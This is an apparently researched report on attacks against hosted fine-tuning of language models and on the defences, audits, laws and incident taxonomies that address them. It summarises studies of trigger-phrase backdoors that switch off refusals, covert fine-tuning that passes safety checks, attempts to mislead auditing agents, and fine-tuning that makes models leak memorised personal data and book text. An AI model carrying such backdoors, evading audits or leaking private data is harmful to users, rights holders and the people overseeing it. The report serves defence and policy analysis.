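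The two surveys disagree about which stage some of these defences belong to. Li and colleagues classify Lisa, which alternates between the customer's task and safety examples, as a defence used during tuning, but Wang and Luan list it among the methods that strengthen a model beforehand. PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's weights for signs of a backdoor, comes after tuning in Li and colleagues' survey and during tuning in Wang and Luan's. Li and colleagues have the better case on both, since Lisa runs inside the customer's job and PEFTGuard needs trained weights to inspect.

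BackdoorAlign also fits awkwardly into their own scheme. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's file, each beginning with a secret string of random text, and later puts the same string in front of every prompt to bring out safe behaviour. Li and colleagues classify this as "before tuning", but no single phase describes it, because it changes the training data and then operates for as long as the model is in use. It suits a hosted service well because the provider controls both the training and the prompts.

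### Three places to intervene

A stage label is useful in practice if it tells a defender where to act. Apart from checking files and testing models, a provider can strengthen the base model before customers fine-tune it, constrain the fine-tuning, or repair the fine-tuned copy. Liu and colleagues add the earlier option of filtering harmful text out of the pre-training data, to reduce the dangerous knowledge that later fine-tuning could bring back.

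Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested VaccineBooster, a method for strengthening the base model. It combines two older methods, Vaccine and Booster. The provider applies it once, during the model's safety training, and doesn't need to see any customer's data.

The part that comes from Vaccine protects the model's internal signals. When the model processes a harmful prompt from the safety data, each of its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, produces a list of numbers h. The training code finds the direction g in which a change to h would most quickly increase the error on the safe answer. It pushes h a fixed distance ρ in that direction and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway:

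h̃ = h + ρ · g / ‖g‖

Later fine-tuning tends to shift these signals, so the aim is a model that stays safe when they move a little.

The part that comes from Booster protects the parameters. The code computes the gradient g<sub>h</sub> on harmful examples, meaning the direction and rate at which changes to the parameters would alter the error on them. It takes a small trial step towards answering those examples, computes the gradient again as g̃<sub>h</sub>, and restores the original parameters. A large difference between the two gradients means that a harmful run would make quick progress from this point. VaccineBooster adds the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the ordinary safety gradient g<sub>s</sub>:

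g<sub>final</sub> = g<sub>s</sub> + λ(g<sub>h</sub> − g̃<sub>h</sub>)

Over many steps, this should move the model towards parameters from which harmful training progresses slowly. Each step takes about four times as much computation as a step of ordinary safety training, but customers' own runs take no more than before.

Akram and colleagues applied this to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 using BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety training, and then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. OpenAI's moderation model scored the resulting answers at 0.315, the lowest (and so the safest) score among the defences they compared. A version that used only Booster refused more often, on five of ten prompts (50%). Each figure comes from a single run on ten prompts. Akram and colleagues present the trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals as a pattern they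 observed, and ten prompts are too few to support a stronger claim.

An ordinary adapter can disturb the parts of the model that produce refusals, so SaLoRA constrains the training. It uses a small set of harmful prompts with safe answers to identify the internal directions that matter for safety, and stores the result as a fixed module. During the customer's run, this module restricts the adapter's changes to directions at right angles to those, so learning the task should leave refusals intact. Li and colleagues tested this older method on newer models in 2026.

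Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters and Qwen3 with four billion. Both were "instruct" versions, trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The training file had 5,000 examples, 250 of them harmful. Llama failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA and 84% after SaLoRA. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 88%, so a provider that relied on SaLoRA alone would still have released two unsafe models.

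The test of SaLoRA on harmless data could not show whether the method prevents a loss of safety, because ordinary LoRA training caused no loss. Llama refused 82% of harmful requests before training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 95% after an ordinary LoRA run and 99% after a run with SaLoRA. Li and colleagues take these results as support for SaLoRA.

Lisa made about as much difference as SaLoRA. With 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama and from 90.0% to 77.5% on Qwen. Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on the customer's task hardly changed. But that accuracy stayed between 53% and 56% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time, so the models had learned very little that Lisa could have spoiled.

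Defences often look stronger in their developers' own tests, as Nguyen and colleagues' method did. Methods that constrain training also protect less as the number of passes through the data rises, as Zhang and colleagues found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They argue that this is partly because these methods fix the balance between task and safety in advance, while the way the two goals interact changes during training. A provider could cap the number of passes, but customers with difficult tasks often need more.

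Safe LoRA and Antidote repair a model after fine-tuning, without interfering with the customer's training. Safe LoRA treats the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its raw version as the direction of safety. It compares each layer of the customer's adapter with that direction and adjusts the layers that deviate most. Antidote finds the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

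### Pairing attacks and defences from different phases

If phases were a good guide to defence, a method would work best against attacks from its own phase. Li and colleagues tested defences from one phase against attacks from another. In two of the experiments, they planted a backdoor during tuning, so that a trigger phrase switched off the model's refusals, and then tried to remove it with Antidote or Safe LoRA. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that the model failed to refuse when the trigger was present, before and after each repair.

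| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, raw | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama, 3 billion, raw | 64 → 98 | 74 → 62 |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruct | 84 → 44 | 80 → 70 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, raw | 70 → 70 | 62 → 36 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruct | 4 → 6 | 8 → 0 |

Antidote helped one model substantially and made another much worse. On the raw three-billion-parameter Llama, it also raised the failure rate without the trigger from 4% to 88%, removing most of the refusals that the backdoor had left in place. Safe LoRA did less damage but usually left most of the backdoor working.

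BEAT, a method for detecting prompts that contain a trigger, carried over no better to this backdoor. In its developers' tests it averaged 99.6%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but here it gave a usable signal on only one of the five models. On that model, it caught only 2% of the triggered prompts when Li and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that defences from one phase "rarely generalize to attacks from other phases". Their figures support this, but don't show that the difference in phase was the cause. A repair method is meant to undo what happened during tuning, so pairing it with an attack from that phase is its normal use. Li and colleagues didn't test the same backdoor against a defence that works during tuning, which they needed to do to isolate the effect of the phase.

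Their results for attacks and defences from the same phase are no more encouraging. One of the "cross-phase" experiments was really a same-phase test, because it paired Safe LoRA with LoRATK, an attack that hides a backdoor in an adapter for others to download, and the survey places both after tuning. Safe LoRA lowered the attack's success rate by at most about four percentage points, and in one of the four tests it did not lower it at all. For the phase before tuning, they tested Vaccine against an attacker who edits a model's weights directly. Vaccine cut the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 9.5% in one test but raised it from 20.7% to 40.0% in another. Vaccine and weight editing belong to the same phase, but Vaccine was designed to resist later training, which is a different problem.

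The success rates also vary widely. The same kind of backdoor succeeded 56% of the time on the instruct version of Qwen in one test, but only 4% and 8% of the time before the repairs in the table. With 50 prompts, each answer changes the success rate by two percentage points. All the models had between one and four billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have.

Li and colleagues' explanations indicate that, when choosing a repair, it is more useful to know which parameters the attack changed and what safety training the model had beforehand than to know that the attack happened during tuning. They suggest that Safe LoRA missed LoRATK because the backdoor sat in the model's feed-forward layers, while the safety signal that Safe LoRA relies on is mainly in the attention layers. They also found that repairs could backfire on models without safety training,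 since these models had few refusals to restore.

The phase label is modestly useful because it shows which defences are still available. Once a run has finished, the provider can no longer constrain the training and can only test, repair or withhold the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend repeating the same safety tests after every fine-tuning or adapter update, as programmers retest software after each change. This precaution doesn't depend on the label. They also warn that nobody can yet certify that a model remains aligned after such an update.

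### Covert fine-tuning and auditing agents

Repeating a fixed set of tests may miss a job that a hostile customer designed to pass them. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues obtained a version of GPT-4 that followed harmful requests 99% of the time while passing the checks they tried.

Later work still finds such gaps. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's service and report that all of them evaded existing defences. In 2026, Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that content screening would probably miss. It cut refusals from 74% to 6% on a small Llama model and from 100% to 22% on a small Qwen model. They ran the attack on their own machines, so the results do not show what a commercial service would catch today.

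Egler and colleagues respond with an agent that examines the whole job. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools and decide for itself what to do next. Theirs ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, and worked after training but before anyone could use the fine-tuned copy. It could:

- read individual examples from the training file;
- get a summary of the whole file, so that a few bad examples among many good ones wouldn't escape it;
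- send the same prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned copy and compare the answers;
- write and run short programs;
- run a standard test, using the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues assembled;
- run the same test adapted to whatever it had noticed in the file.

The agent used these tools in any order until it had enough evidence, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its reasons. The provider chooses a cut-off and treats any job that scores at or above it as hostile.

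Egler and colleagues tried this on the eight harmful models and five harmless ones, all of which they had fine-tuned from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. For each set of tools, they audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful models at two false-alarm rates.

| Tools available | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
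|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| File, questions, adapted test, summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% |

In the best result, 56.2%, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models and one of the 100 audits of harmless ones. It flagged each of the eight attacks at least once. But extra tools didn't always help. With the full set of tools, a cut-off of 9 gave one false alarm. Raising it to 10 removed that false alarm but also nearly all the correct detections.

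Pooling several audits made the scores more reliable. In another version, ten agents with only the file and the two models each audited the same job, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further if necessary and gave the final score. This detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this simpler kind took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning run in the study cost $120. A provider could probably afford ten audits, at about $10 plus the cost of the eleventh agent, for most jobs of that size.

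When hostile jobs are rare, a 1% rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged jobs are honest. Suppose that one job in a thousand is hostile. Among 100,000 jobs, an agent with these rates would catch about 56 of the 100 hostile ones and flag about 1,000 honest ones. A provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away roughly 18 honest customers for each hostile one it stopped. The agent would be more useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. The 1% is also uncertain, since it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless models.

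Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One of the five "harmless" models was trained on Alpaca, and the agent got it to list ways of destroying property, which the base model had refused to do. Egler and colleagues count a high score for this model as an error because nobody meant any harm. But they also say a provider may interrupt an honest customer's job if the job has accidentally weakened the model. If "harmful" describes the result of a run rather than the customer's intent, the agent was right about this model, and the agent's true error rate is lower than reported.

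Egler and colleagues acknowledge that hostile customers could still often evade the agent. They expect some to submit data it can't interpret, or to put text in the file meant to mislead it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### A separate stage or a record that links them

The audit happens between training and use, which gives some support for treating that interval as a separate stage. A provider that does so can set aside time for a proper investigation and make sure nobody queries the model before it is done.

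But the agent's success depended on evidence from both before and after the fine-tuning run. Egler and colleagues describe their method as a defence that spans both stages, and the table supports this. The standard test, which uses only the finished model, detected 19.4% of harmful jobs at the 1% rate. Reading only the training file, which exists before the run starts, detected 23.1%. The agent detected 47.7% when it could use what it had read to question the models and adapt the test.

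In the invented case, the provider's tests passed the copy on Monday because none contained the odd phrase. An agent that noticed the phrase in the fifty bad examples could have put it in front of a harmful request and sent the result to both the base model and the copy. The base model would probably have refused and the copy would have complied. Filing the job under "fine-tuning stage" wouldn't have prompted anyone to make that comparison. To make it, the provider needed a record that tied the file to the base model and the copy.

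The same record would help if the audit missed the backdoor. Egler and colleagues leave the monitoring of models in use to future work, so their agent does not cover what happens on Friday. If the provider then noticed the phishing e-mails, it could search Monday's file for the phrase in the customer's prompts and use what it found to repeat the audit. It would still need all three items, so a provider that wants to be able to reopen an audit has to decide before the run what to keep.

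## Whether the law treats the run as deployment or as a new model

The law may make part of that decision for the provider. AI statutes require companies to document, test and report on certain models, and these duties usually begin when a company puts a model on the market or makes a new one. Legislators therefore have to define when a model counts as deployed and when changing it creates a new model. These definitions determine who owes which duties, while a security taxonomy groups similar attacks, so a statute and a taxonomy can classify the same fine-tuning run differently without either being wrong.

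### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It defines deploying such a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines deployment the same way and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

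Neither definition mentions fine-tuning APIs, but "modification" plainly covers them. A company that lets customers fine-tune a frontier model is therefore deploying it, even if nobody sends it a prompt. NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, puts the fine-tuning itself in the training stage.

Both statutes exclude access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the frontier model. This exclusion would cover a trusted tester who fine-tunes an unreleased model to look for weaknesses. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary customer who fine-tunes a model to get a chatbot for its own business. A private trial in which selected customers fine-tune an unfinished model and report problems would be harder to classify.

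It is less clear whether the fine-tuned copy is a new frontier model. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) quotes the part about fine-tuning but omits the words about the developer, which are hard to apply to a hosted run. The customer orders the change and the provider's code makes it, so either could be said to "apply" it. But the original run counts too, so a copy of a frontier model is probably over the threshold whoever ordered the fine-tuning.

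That doesn't make the customer a frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job seems to meet the first condition but uses only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for the second. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly excludes companies that only build on other companies' models, including through APIs, and companies that only host such models, though it doesn't mention fine-tuning by name. If a customer fine-tunes a model on a platform that only hosts other companies' models, the only frontier developer may be the model's original developer, which has no part in the run.

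The original developer could still have to report on the copy. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, among other things. A company could hardly offer fine-tuning if it had to do this for every customer's job. Neither statute defines "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide what counts. Such a developer could probably exclude customers' runs, as long as it made that clear in its framework.

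Harmful fine-tuning might also count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. It is unclear whether covert fine-tuning is unauthorised, since the provider accepted the job, but only because the customer deceived it. If the run trained an adapter, it may not count as modification either, because the original weights never changed. The phishing e-mails in the invented case injured nobody, so that case wouldn't qualify as this type of incident anyway.

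### The European Union's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to issue fines since 2 August 2026.

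A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, and access through an API is enough, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, the Commission considers it the same model, whatever the original provider does to it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that a company can never create a new model by fine-tuning its own.

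A footnote in the guidelines covers fine-tuning through an API. Whether the original provider or someone else is modifying the model depends on the case, and an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights". In most hosted runs the company that trained the model keeps that control, which suggests that the company is the modifier and that the copy is legally the same model as the base. Its duties to keep documentation current and, for the most powerful models, to keep assessing risks would then extend to the copy. The answer could change if the customer downloads the weights, as Thinking Machines may allow.

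But control of the weights is only one factor. The guidelines describe downstream modifiers as separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf, and a retailer training its own chatbot fits that description well. If the customer is the modifier, it becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for significance is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

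Hosted customers often don't know how much computing went into training the original model and may be unable to estimate it. In that case, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original is a model "with systemic risk" (a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations), and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. A customer below the threshold may still have duties for the product it builds, because the Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them.

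The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider use of personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of these changes would alter when a modifier becomes a provider. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the same day in 2026, which is probably an error rather than the date of a new edition.

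### An illustration with assumed numbers

Suppose that a base model has 100 billion parameters and that training it took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A customer fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens, counting repeated passes through the file. The Commission's guidelines give a common approximation for the computing C that a large language model needs in training, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

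C ≈ 6 × P × D

For the customer's run, this gives:

C ≈ 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

An adapter would take somewhat fewer operations, because the code doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights. The table compares the run with five legal thresholds. One comes from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have regulated a fine-tuned version of a regulated model in its own right once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

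| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the customer's run |
|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of the original training | 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 556,000 |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 278,000 |
| EU fallback, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 2,800 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): fine-tuning a regulated model | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 million |
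| SB 53 and RAISE: frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 8.3 million |

The third row wouldn't apply to this model because it is large enough to count as a model with systemic risk, but even that row's threshold is thousands of times the run's compute.

The customer would need about 11 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original training compute. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so a third of the compute means a third as much text. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given file takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, and a fixed threshold would have treated the two differently.

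The Commission also counts some inference as training. When a company estimates the total compute used to build a powerful model, it should include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later discards. The answers a model generates during a reinforcement learning run seem to count as synthetic data. If so, the compute used to generate them should be included too.

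### What a compute threshold misses

Compute measures how much training took place, not what the model learned. In the invented case, replacing the fifty harmful examples with polite ones of the same length would not have changed the number of operations. Qi and colleagues removed most of a commercial model's refusals with only ten harmful examples, and no realistic compute threshold could separate a run that small from harmless fine-tuning.

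The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute figure only indicates when such a change is likely. A lawyer could therefore argue that a small run meets the test if it removes a powerful model's refusals. The Commission's FAQ weakens this argument by stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the threshold.

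The guidelines raise another problem for that argument. A company can't keep its model out of the systemic risk class by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and the safeguards only reduce it. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning away the refusals removes a safeguard from a model the law already treated as risky, and doesn't obviously create a different model.

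The original provider should therefore plan for harmful fine-tuning. The Commission shifts duties to the modifier when a change exceeds the threshold, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect systemic risk. That suggests, although the guidelines don't state it, that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. This expectation is sensible for a hosted run, since the provider can screen the training file and test the fine-tuned copy.

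Legislators have good reasons to use compute anyway. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but a company can estimate it fairly easily before training starts. California's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the decision is and whether outsiders can verify it. A test based on refusals would do badly on the first criterion, because an honest customer training on Alpaca would find out only after training whether the law applied.

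A low threshold would also put duties on people who can't carry them out. If every run on a model with systemic risk made the customer a provider, a retailer that changed its chatbot's tone would have to notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and protect weights held on someone else's servers. A criminal who fine-tuned a model to write phishing e-mails probably wouldn't comply. The threshold is reasonable for deciding who must document a new model, but it is almost useless for finding harmful runs, and falling below it is not evidence that a customer's run is safe.

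### Testing major updates in the UK code

Under the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. The standard that the European standards body ETSI based on the code has the same provision.

Whether a customer's run is such an update depends on whose product has changed. The run doesn't change the model that the base model's other users have, so it isn't an update for them. But if the company behind a school's chatbot switches from the base model to a fine-tuned copy, the students get a system that may behave quite differently. That looks very much like a major update to the chatbot, so the company has reason to test it again, even if the provider has already tested the copy. A hostile customer who keeps a copy for private use has no product to update, so only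 the provider could be expected to run the tests.

The word "major" is also hard to apply. Almost every hosted run is minor in the amount of computing it uses, but it may still have a major effect on behaviour. Nobody can know this without testing the copy, and the label is supposed to trigger that test. A provider can avoid this circularity by testing every copy before use, as OpenAI does.

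## Four ways to record a run, tested on difficult cases

A provider that tests every copy will eventually find a harmful one and have to record it in an incident log. If the log has one column for the stage of the attack, the provider can enter "training", "deployment" or a separate label, "fine-tuning". The provider could also replace the column with several fields, each recording a different fact about the run.

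### The best case for each option

"Training" is the easiest label to apply, because whoever fills in the log only has to know whether the run changed a model's parameters. It also groups hosted runs with poisoning and other attacks that, unlike a jailbreak, leave the provider with a model to repair or withdraw.

The argument for "deployment" is that a customer can attack this way only because of how the provider released the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that a developer can publish a model's weights or host the model behind an API, and that this choice affects whether attackers have model control. A provider can stop harmful hosted runs by closing its fine-tuning service, without changing how it trains its own models. Filing the incident under "deployment" brings it to the people who decide how to release models and can suspend the customer's account.

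The case for a separate stage is that fine-tuning starts from an existing model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a work on copyright, describes training as turning data into a model, whereas fine-tuning "transforms a model into another model". This matters for safety because a model can lose its refusals only if it has already learned to refuse. A separate label also lets readers of the log count the incidents that involve fine-tuning.

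Separate fields have the longest history in computer security. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, drew on nearly a decade of reports to CERT/CC, the response centre that the US government set up after the Internet worm of 1988. They found that simple lists of attack types didn't work well because real attackers combine methods, so one attack belongs under several headings and different people choose different ones. Their scheme uses separate fields for the attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, result and objective.

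In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues similarly separate the phase of a fine-tuning run from the safety training the model has already had. They call the two "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that neither can be worked out from the other. They also write that their three phases are not mutually exclusive.

### Six fields for a hosted run

The fields below are a synthesis, not a published standard, though several have precedents. Howard and Longstaff describe an earlier taxonomy, by Landwehr and others, that separated when a flaw entered a product from how it entered and where it was. Google's risk map separates the introduction of a risk from its exposure.

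| Field | Possible answers | Answer for the invented job |
|---|---|---|
| What the computation does | Updates parameters, answers prompts, or both | Updates parameters |
| Whether the base model is live | Yes or no | Yes |
| Who started the run | The customer, the provider, or someone using a stolen account | The customer |
| Who supplied the data | The customer, an outsider, the provider, the model itself, or unknown | Unknown on Monday; probably the customer by Friday |
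| What was changed | The base model, a separate copy, or nothing that lasts | A separate copy |
| When harm could first appear | During the run, once someone can query the copy, or never | Monday, once the copy had passed its tests |

The last answer is Monday, even though the customer sent the phishing e-mails on Friday, because the field records when harm became possible. An investigator would want both dates, since the provider could still have prevented the harm in the four days between them.

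These fields leave out the responsible team, because a company can reorganise its teams without changing the run. They also leave out the attacker's goal, because NIST's taxonomy already covers goals such as misuse and privacy compromise. The fields would therefore work best alongside that taxonomy.

### Three tests

Howard and Longstaff write that the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should not overlap, should cover every possibility, and should be clear, repeatable, widely acceptable and useful. They expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these six properties. For an incident log, three practical tests cover most of what matters.

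The first is whether two people who code the same case independently give the same answer. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, compare this with biology, where two animals of the same species always go into the same groups. Any of the four options can do fairly well here if the log comes with a written rule, such as "if parameters changed, write training" or "if the base model was on sale, write deployment". Without a rule, two careful people could read NIST's definitions and label the same run differently.

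The second test is whether the entry helps a reader find someone who can act. In the invented case, "deployment" points to the team that ran the service, but "training" may not. "Fine-tuning" works if the provider has a fine-tuning team and keeps its own safety training out of the category. The separate fields are more specific, which helps the provider choose a response. It should warn an honest customer who got the data from an outsider, and consider suspending the account if the customer wrote the data.

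Finally, different organisations should be able to compare their counts. The *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, recommends shared categories for incident response teams partly so that they can "compare and merge statistics". Hosted runs cause the most trouble on this test because organisations may follow different rules, even if each rule is clear.

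### The same 20 incidents, counted four ways

Suppose a provider records 20 incidents in a year. Ten are attacks at inference (such as jailbreaks), six are poisoning attacks on the laboratory's own training, and four are harmful hosted runs. Every row of this table describes these same 20 incidents.

| Label for the four hosted runs | Training | Deployment | Fine-tuning | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
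| Training | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | – | 100% |
| Deployment | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) | – | 100% |
| Both | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) | – | 120% |
| Fine-tuning | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) | 100% |

Deployment accounts for either 50% or 70% of the incidents, depending on the single-label rule. The difference equals the fraction of incidents that are hosted runs, which here is 4/20, or 20 percentage points. If only one incident in a hundred were a hosted run, the difference would be one point, and few readers would notice it. The choice of rule therefore matters more as hosted runs make up more of the log.

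A change in the filing rule can also look like a trend. If the provider filed hosted runs under training one year and under deployment the next, its count of deployment incidents would rise from 10 to 14, or 40%, even if the same incidents had happened in both years.

Using both labels can be reasonable. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which many European response teams use, warns that an incident can involve several of its classes. Entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, have more than one parent category on average, and MITRE describes exclusive categories as a goal that needs further work. The 120% total makes sense if the provider explains that each figure is the share of incidents involving that stage. The figures become misleading when someone puts them in a pie chart, or subtracts deployment's 70% from 100% and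 concludes that training accounts for 30%.

The provider could also count each hosted run as half an incident in each stage. That gives 12 for deployment and 8 for training, or 60% and 40%. The shares add up to 100%, but they don't show whether there were any hosted runs.

The fine-tuning label works better because it lists the four hosted runs separately, so a reader can add them to either of the other totals and compare the log with one that follows a different rule. This works only if the category contains nothing but hosted runs. If two of the six laboratory incidents had involved the laboratory's own fine-tuning data, a category for all fine-tuning would contain six incidents, and the reader couldn't tell how many came from customers.

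With separate fields, the provider can report that parameters changed in 10 incidents, 14 involved a live model (assuming the 10 attacks at inference did), and 4 were in both groups. Because the groups overlap, their percentages don't have to sum to 100%.

### Fine-tuning to draw out private data

One kind of attack uses fine-tuning to recover private data that the base model had already learned. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it in their section on direct prompting, where the attacker is the main user of a system and works through queries, but they add that "this is not a direct prompting attack". The attacker does use queries to extract the data, but only after a training run has changed the model so that it can or will output it.

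*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In earlier attacks, a jailbroken model might give someone's e-mail address, but the address was usually invented, apparently because later training had overwritten what the model had memorized. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ten genuine examples of personal details and then queried the fine-tuned copy about other people. It gave nearly 70% of the e-mail addresses correctly, and the attack cost less than $20.

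To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined GPT-2, an older open model. Most of its layers still held the links between names and personal details, and only the last layer had largely lost them. Fine-tuning on a few examples restored the links in that layer for other details of the same kind. The attack recovered up to 35.19% of the private e-mail addresses from a collection of company e-mails, but only 2.08% of the social security numbers in another dataset. OpenAI acknowledged the findings. The figures for its service apply to the service as it was in 2023.

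The same thing can happen with books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' APIs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker, to expand plot summaries into full passages. A company building a writing assistant might order this kind of training. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of passages from 81 other books and collected 100 answers to each summary. For each book, they measured the share of its words that appeared in the answers as part of a matching sequence of at least five words.

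Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of a book on average by this measure, and its longest matching passage was 26 words. When the researchers trained the models on one author and tested them on others, the average across the three models was 48.54%, and the longest passages exceeded 460 words. These averages overstate the extent of the copying, because about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. But some books were reproduced in much longer runs. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the text.

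The fine-tuning data didn't have to come from the books the model reproduced, or even be under copyright. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's, while synthetic stories had little effect. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on text from the original training data lets a model recall other text it memorised during that training. An experiment with Llama 3.1 supports this. The raw version reproduced a lot of text, the version with safety training reproduced almost none, and fine-tuning brought most of it back.

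In these attacks, private data enters the base model during its original training, a hosted run makes it accessible, and a later query reveals it. The label "training" could refer to either the original training or the hosted run, and the two are easy to confuse. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that the revealed data comes from the original training, not from the customer's file. "Deployment" fits the query, but someone who read only that word might look for a jailbreak.

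The label "deployment" is more useful for identifying who can act. An upload check is unlikely to flag Woolf's novels, so the provider has a better chance of stopping the leak by filtering the fine-tuned copy's answers. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores. But a filter can't remove the text from the base model, so the people who chose the original training data may also need to know about the leak.

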